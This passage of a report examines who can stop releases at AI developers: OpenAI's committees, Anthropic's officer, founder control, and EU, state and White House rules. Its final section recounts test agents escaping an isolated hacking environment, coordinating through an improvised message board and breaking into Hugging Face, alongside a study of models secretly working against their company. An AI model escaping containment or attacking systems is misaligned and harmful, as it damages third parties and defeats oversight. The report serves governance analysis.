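The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or protecting it better, and OpenAI's leaders then make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains these levels, the leaders may reject the group's advice. Stelling and colleagues point out that the leaders may also decide without the group taking part, so the group, like TSB's risk staff, can advise against a release but cannot stop it.

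At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is the body outside management that can stop a launch. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and that the committee gained the authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns.

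The committee's current position comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that controlled a business, and it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

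Under these terms, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' gains, when they make decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards from the company or halt a release. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but Fortune (2025) reported that he can attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions.

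The committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Most boards could not offer such good evidence that they use their power, but OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked them to give up very much.

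### How independent the committee is

When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members apart from Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's. If the Foundation voted to remove the company's directors, most of the people voting would be removing themselves. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. He also joined the committee. His appointment appears to meet the requirement because he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

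The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Four or five directors without staff have to rely on tests that the company designed and ran. The Post Office board was in a similar position until it commissioned its own experts, but it did not follow up on their findings.

It is also unclear what counts as a safety and security decision, because OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority. Suppose the company's engineers find a cheaper way to train a model that also makes its reasoning harder to monitor. If managers class this as a research choice, the committee might never hear about it, as happened with the stalling cars at GM.

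The board appears to have kept its committee, contrary to a claim made in May by AI Brief (2026), an anonymous publication. It said that OpenAI had reorganised the committee and moved safety evaluation mainly into its technical staff. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same month to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, major changes go to the "Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors of the OpenAI Foundation". The Foundation described the committee in the same way in September, as did OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) in November.

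The November post leaves some doubt about how often the committee and its advisers get involved. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. But it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The wording could just be loose, or some decisions could go to neither. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model that autumn, but it is unclear from the post whether managers or the committee stopped it.

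The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The committee would keep its legal powers either way, but it would know less about a model if fewer people tested it.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also makes two companies in the OpenAI group responsible for legal compliance, one for the United States and one for the European Union, but it names no responsible individual. A British bank could not leave this out, because its regulators would want to know which senior manager is responsible for the work.

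### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already tested its formal power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman, was not at the meeting. The board removed him as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

The directors had the legal right to do this. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can vote its board out, and the structure existed to let directors put the mission ahead of investors. But by the next day, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted both men back. On 19 November it appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

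Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter that day threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. On 22 November both men returned under a new three-member board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director who stayed.

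The board could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone stay and work for his successor. An AI company depends largely on its researchers, and Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built the same kind of model at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board overseeing them. The directors could reasonably have concluded that standing by the dismissal would not serve the mission.

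The directors also made it hard for anyone to take their side. Their announcement accused Altman of concealing information but gave no example, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not check. A board with a record of specific incidents could have shown it to senior staff, though it might still have lost.

The 2023 crisis tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, which is different from the power to stop a model. Few researchers would resign over a one-month delay to a release, and the two formal delays that Kolter described caused no revolt. The power to delay releases, which directors can use several times a year, may therefore be more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive, which they can use once. But if a chief executive ignored a delay, the board would need the power of dismissal to enforce it, and the 2023 dismissal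 was reversed after employees threatened to resign.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its safety policy. Under the 2025 version, staff wrote one report on what a new model could do and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether to go ahead, and sent their decision and the reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release.

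An officer with this power is closer to a British senior manager than any post at the other four companies, because outsiders can tell which two posts are responsible for a release. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent for having such an executive, the highest score of the twelve, but could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The officer approved models and also took anonymous reports from staff that Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Internal auditors may not review their own work, and the officer's two roles raise the same objection. Anthropic partly addressed it by promising a way to send complaints about the officer to board members.

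The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees would eventually choose a majority. The policy entitled them to see reports and comment on changes to it, but not to veto a release. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the board to act or elect directors who would, and that could take much longer than the few days before a launch. Anthropic has also said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

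Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, changed what the officer and the chief executive have to enforce. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That promise no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular reports about risk.

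Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead, but every developer could reason the same way. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. The change also makes it harder to hold the decision-makers to account, because an auditor can check whether a safeguard is missing, but the size of Anthropic's lead is a matter of opinion, and the people judging it have a financial interest in continuing.

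### Founders who control the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns shares with ten votes each that give him a majority of the votes, so he can elect the directors he prefers. His control would be a simpler obstacle for a director who wanted to block a release than the one OpenAI's board faced. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, and therefore over xAI.

The directors of a founder-controlled company still owe it their honest judgement and may lawfully vote against the founder. They can also delay a decision, or resign in public as Gérard Magnin did at EDF. But a founder who is determined to release a model can replace the directors without needing pressure from employees, such as a letter signed by 670 of them.

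When a founder controls the company, there is little doubt about who owns a decision. The founder can also stop a model overnight, even if investors complain. However, accountability requires someone who can impose a consequence, and nobody inside the company can remove the founder. The only remaining checks are the courts, regulators and the founder's own conscience. An outsider assessing safety at Meta or xAI should therefore focus less on which committee recommends what than on whether the founder must give reasons in writing and whether anyone outside the company can act on them.

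### What twelve companies promise on paper

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published their evaluation in December 2025. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company got 0 if its framework did not mention the subject, 25 if it covered the subject partly and with few details, and 100 if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. The overall score gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

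Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, where the median was 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap is so wide because developers could borrow practices like board committees and internal audit from other industries but mostly have not. Some methods for measuring the risks of a new model, however, may not exist yet.

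OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90 percent for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its board received reports but had no designated committee. The other nine companies scored 10 percent or less.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, for stating that its framework is subject to the company's normal independent internal audit. Two years after Schuett recommended internal audit to frontier developers, most of them had not published any role for auditors in AI safety.

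These scores measure published text, not practice. Amazon and Meta are large listed companies with internal auditors, so their zeros mean only that their frameworks gave those auditors no stated role. A company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. A company can also score well for having a process even if it is badly designed.

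The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Meta ranked slightly above Google in this evaluation, but below it in two other comparisons that also counted factors such as published research. The evaluation discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

Still, a published commitment has some value even if the company's practice differs, because employees and regulators can hold the company to it. If a firm won't write down who can stop a release, employees and regulators have no commitment to enforce. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

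### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same kind of access as its employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Developers had previously hired outsiders to test individual models, but these evaluators would work inside the company and could, in principle, see how it makes decisions.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as a step towards its commitments under that autumn's White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

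- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models might secretly work against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests of finished models, with a longer second assessment planned for early 2027.
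- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators get access to material that few outsiders have seen, including unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

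The four face substantial limits, however. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

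The four also won't check whether OpenAI is following its own safety policies, as thezvi notes. An internal auditor would do this, but OpenAI's framework doesn't assign the job to an auditor either. The agreements cover access and publication, so a bad finding could embarrass OpenAI, but its leaders and the Safety and Security Committee would still decide what to do about it.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, that the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. There are decent reasons for some of the restrictions, since internal messages contain trade secrets and private remarks, and an evaluator who misunderstands a joke could do real damage. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and employees do not need permission to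 talk to most of their colleagues. If GM had chosen in advance whom Valukas could speak to, he might never have heard about the "GM nod".

Employees may also be unsure what they can safely tell an outsider. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside groups. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for an investigation of a serious incident that summer. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before. OpenAI answered that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in Financial Express.

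Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who do not know what they may share will tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing what staff may tell evaluators without asking, and by letting evaluators report directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee would then have a source of information that managers do not control.

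### Whether a board can contain a catastrophe

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance expert at Harvard, argued soon after Altman's return that corporate governance cannot be enough to control the risk from AI. According to a December 2023 summary in Board Agenda, he argued that once an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", so governments have to regulate the risk, and good corporate governance can help only until they do.

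Tallarita's main reason was the profit motive. A company that takes its social purpose seriously must restrain both its investors and its executives, and he thought nobody had yet designed a structure that does this reliably. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency for profit to eventually override social goals "amoral drift". Appointing directors who are independent of investors and managers is not enough, because they may have no reason to pursue the social goal. Tallarita suggested giving them incentives to do so and having outsiders examine their decisions. He thought that private governance, if it could work at all, was most likely to do so by making safety profitable.

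He also wanted boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning people who see the risks differently from those who build AI. He thought the board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of this because it contained many AI experts, and that its more businesslike replacement might have too little as well. Christiano's appointment shows that expertise and scepticism can go together. He is about as close to the field as anyone could be, but Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A committee that must question test results needs some expertise and some scepticism.

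The law professors Fan and Nguyen have more faith in boards. They accept that the unusual structures AI companies have invented create conflicts of interest, but they would fix this by using company law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. A committee has a large advantage over a regulator because it can see a model before release and question the people who tested it. Making the committee compulsory would also stop a company from quietly abolishing it when it became inconvenient.

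This proposal would require legislation, which is part of what Tallarita wants. It would probably do some good at a company like OpenAI, whose committee already seems able to delay a model. It would do much less at Meta or xAI unless the law also stopped the founder from removing committee members.

Even a well-protected committee can stop only its own company's model. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, and a board at any other developer would face the same problem of losing ground to rivals if it paused alone. A government can order every developer within its borders to pause at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival, though the government would still have to worry about developers abroad.

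## What laws and agreements require of AI developers' boards

By December 2026, frontier AI developers faced a European law with a voluntary code attached, statutes in three American states and an agreement with the White House. Most of these rules require a developer to describe its safety process, follow it and report serious incidents. They deal much less with who inside the company makes the decisions.

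| Instrument | Whom the developer must name | What it must write down | Who sees it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The committee and executives responsible for systemic risk, by position | A safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports and key decisions | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | The Commission can act under the AI Act, including by fines and recalls |
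| California SB 53 | Nobody | A framework, a report on each model and incident reports | The public, and a state office for incidents and internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Three contact people and the main owners | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
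| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Contact people | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report | The public and state officials, after redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | A board committee, an internal team and an outside auditor | Internal controls and audit reports | The board committee | No legal penalty |

### The European code

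The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. It is not legally binding, as Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, and a company may show that it complies with the Act by other means. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code contains the most detailed of these rules on who should do what at an AI developer. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

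- Oversight belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run activities such as research and product development. They manage the risks that their own work creates, and assign parts of the job to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
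- Assurance belongs to someone like the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

This is close to the Three Lines Model, with a board committee at the top. It also makes the executives who build a model, as well as the head of safety, accountable for its dangers.

A company that follows the whole list can presume it has met the commitment, though it may arrange the jobs differently if that suits its structure. Under the Code, boards should also oversee whether the people doing these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff of its own, so it might struggle to satisfy a strict reading of this provision.

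Under the Code, developers list positions rather than personal names. A developer could write "Head of Research" in its framework, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to ask who held the job when something went wrong. British bank regulators know who holds such a job in advance because they approve the individual. But the AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company approving it, so it can check whether a position is missing.

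Signatories also promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing it. Neither this promise nor the one on responsibilities specifies who makes the decision, and neither gives the board committee a veto. A chief executive could therefore approve every release alone while the committee oversaw the process.

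The company must keep track of its "key decisions" on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request, but it need not keep them in one place and may compile them when the office asks. If the office asked after an accident, the company would be compiling them when everyone already knew the outcome.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also lets it fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, not the Code, so a company with no board risk committee would not be breaking the law for that reason alone. It would, however, have to persuade the Commission that it managed systemic risk properly by other means.

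CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could make AI meaningfully safer if enough companies adopt it. Meta refused to sign the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to GPAI Safeguards, an anonymous website. Enforcement also depends on staff who understand the models. The independent experts who led the drafting urged the Commission in 2025 to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of tracking developments at the frontier.

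### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

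The framework required by California's SB 53 has to cover ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), but the statute does not specify the practices. Another is how the company reviews its tests and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally, but the developer does not have to identify the reviewer. The statute puts no duty on a named officer or on the board. Google's 2025 framework left decisions to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and wording that vague might well be enough to comply.

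SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework sends major changes to its Safety and Security Committee, so leaving the committee out could now break the law as well as company policy. But this also gives developers a bad incentive to keep their frameworks vague, since a specific promise, such as board review of every release, becomes a legal obligation. Public comparison of the frameworks may push developers the other way.

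The penalties are also small, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. A developer that broke its own framework to beat a rival to market might regard the penalty as a minor expense.

California officials receive more safety information from AI developers than the public does. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary with the companies' names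 removed.

SB 53 affects boards through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give employees who deal with the risks the law covers a way to report dangers anonymously, and must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share an accusation with the officer or director accused.

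The directors do not have to act on what they read. But the suit against GM's directors failed partly because the warnings had reached only people far below them. Directors who receive written warnings every quarter could not use that defence. Shareholders of a Delaware company can also ask to inspect papers of this kind.

The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for taking a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients, so an employee who reported a concern to one of the groups now working inside OpenAI would need protection from another law.

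New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mostly matches California's law. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. That phrase gives the attorney general somewhat better grounds to object to an evasive paragraph on governance.

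New York has stricter rules about naming people, but they don't necessarily cover those with the most power over a developer. A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must list three contacts, whose role under the act is to receive questions from officials. It must also list anyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held developer, but for a publicly traded one, only those who own at least half. A founder like Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its stock, might not appear.

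The RAISE Act puts no duty on a named executive or the board either, but it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask developers to report who approves each release. It is much less clear whether it could also give that person legal duties, as British regulators do with bank managers.

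### Illinois brings in auditors

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Law firms say it follows the same template as the other two laws, and none of their summaries mentions a duty on a named officer or the board. The main addition is that, from January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on safety frameworks.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). This is the closest any of the three states' laws comes to addressing who is in charge. The word "empowerment" gives the auditor grounds to check whether a head of safety can delay a release. But the act does not define internal controls, and the phrase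 describes what an auditor must examine without clearly requiring the company to appoint anyone.

The rules on the auditor are more specific. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), which describes the bill as the legislature passed it. The lead auditor must also sign the report, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. So an outsider must sign a judgement of the company's process, but the executive who runs that process may not have to sign anything.

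Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but the first auditors of frontier AI will have to work out much of their method themselves. They can also hold a company only to the framework it wrote, so an audit against a framework with few commitments will be easy to pass.

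The developer sends its report to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and publishes a copy with a summary. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, which the company must keep while it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward. Officials may therefore see only the redacted report that the public sees. DLA Piper's summary of the law also mentions no requirement to give the report to the board, though a company would be unwise to withhold it.

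Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. Licensing would help with a weakness of the Illinois system, in which developers choose and pay their own auditors.

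### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed that companies training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
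2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer goes further than any of the state laws, none of which clearly requires a board committee. It would also be new for most developers, judging by their 2025 frameworks.

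CNA (2026) reported that officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

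The wording on boards is the weakest, because the companies have promised only an aim. The order of the steps is also odd, since an auditor hired in December may spend a month without an agreed minimum standard to test against, and each company may end up writing its own. But a hiring deadline is easy to check, and a company that misses it will have to explain why it failed to do what the others did. The dates also come much sooner than the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

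### What the accord leaves open

Nobody has defined "independent". A commentary published by Mondaq notes that the accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and gives the government no role in choosing or approving them. The word is just as vague when applied to directors. At Meta, a committee's members could all have no business ties to the company, yet Zuckerberg could still vote them off the board. OpenAI would have to decide whether its existing committee counts, because it belongs to the Foundation's board and not the company's.

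The accord also contains no audit standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body to write AI safety standards, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The companies know the technology best and could produce usable standards quickly. But they would be writing the standards that their own auditors apply to them, and they would have trouble agreeing on one that any of the three expected to fail.

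Under the accord, the board committee receives the audit reports, but the companies do not have to publish them. If the committee and the chief executive both preferred to keep quiet about a bad audit, nobody outside the company would know about the problem. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the public will see a redacted report, but the law does not clearly require that the board receive it.

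Finally, the accord does not explicitly give anyone the authority to hold back a model. The committee is supposed to "ensure" that the company fixes the problems it finds, and a determined chair could argue that this is impossible without the power to hold back the model in the meantime. The company could reply that it will fix the problem after release and send the committee regular updates. A short amendment could usefully state that a model with an unresolved serious finding may not go ahead until the committee agrees in writing.

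### A familiar model without its enforcement

Supporters of the accord can say that it spreads an arrangement that banks and listed companies already use. The Mondaq commentary argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which could soon be obsolete. A voluntary agreement was also quick. Companies that had publicly disagreed about safety all accepted the same four layers without waiting for Congress.

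Independent checks have a better record in financial reporting than in product safety. Independent audits probably make company accounts more reliable, but in the United States they are backed by laws with criminal penalties, such as Sarbanes-Oxley. TSB's IT migration failed despite similar checks. Such checks give directors a better chance of hearing bad news but cannot make them act on it.

The accord creates no penalties and no agency to supervise it, so opponents mainly complain that companies can ignore it without consequence. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's history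 supports the more cautious view, since its promise to pause was also voluntary and the company later weakened it.

Still, other laws could give the accord some force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its controls had passed an independent audit when they had failed, an attorney general could sue. And if a committee at a Delaware company knowingly ignored an auditor's warning of an approaching disaster, the company's shareholders would have the kind of evidence that helped the first suit against Boeing's directors. Both routes depend on somebody finding out, which is another reason why publication matters.

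The signatories could also make the promise enforceable without waiting for a new law. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and a developer could write the board committee, its membership and its power to hold back a model into the framework that California already requires. Breaking the promise would then be a violation, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would check compliance every year. A developer that intended to keep the commitment would lose little except the freedom to drop it later.

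## How responsibility worked in the AI incidents of 2026

Before the six companies signed the White House accord, three of them had admitted that their models had hacked real computer systems during testing. OpenAI was the first, in July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta followed within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has published the most about what its staff knew and when, so its incidents are the easiest to examine as an inquiry would.

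### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so it can decide what safeguards they need. It switches off some safeguards during these tests to measure a model's full ability, and relies on an isolated environment to keep the model off the internet. The models run as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. In July, agents taking a test called ExploitGym reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers.

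OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, supplies the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What staff and monitoring systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Continued testing |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
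| 5–6 July | A shared software service crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Nobody noticed the attack | Continued testing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data |
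| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |
| 23–25 July | | Shut down the prototype and related models |

On 27 June, responders already knew about the message board and had linked it to ExploitGym. A separate team had seen much the same thing in May. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

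An inquiry would probably question the restart of 7 July most closely. OpenAI resumed the tests that day, only two days after it discovered a serious break-in on a service that its agents used. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers the same events. It is a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts working under a United Nations mandate. According to the summary in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The panel relied on the companies' disclosures and an outside review that OpenAI had invited, so its brief adds little independent evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew.

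A sympathetic explanation for the decision of 27 June is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so odd network activity may have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The forbidden internet access in May is harder to excuse, because isolation was what made it acceptable to switch off the other protections.

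### Who decided, and what the board did

OpenAI's account of its response refers to "on-call response staff", "responders" and "leaders". It does not identify who was responsible for the decision to let the test continue in June or to restart the tests in July. Once OpenAI understood the scale of the incident, the teams handling it reported regularly to executive leadership, so top managers knew by late July.

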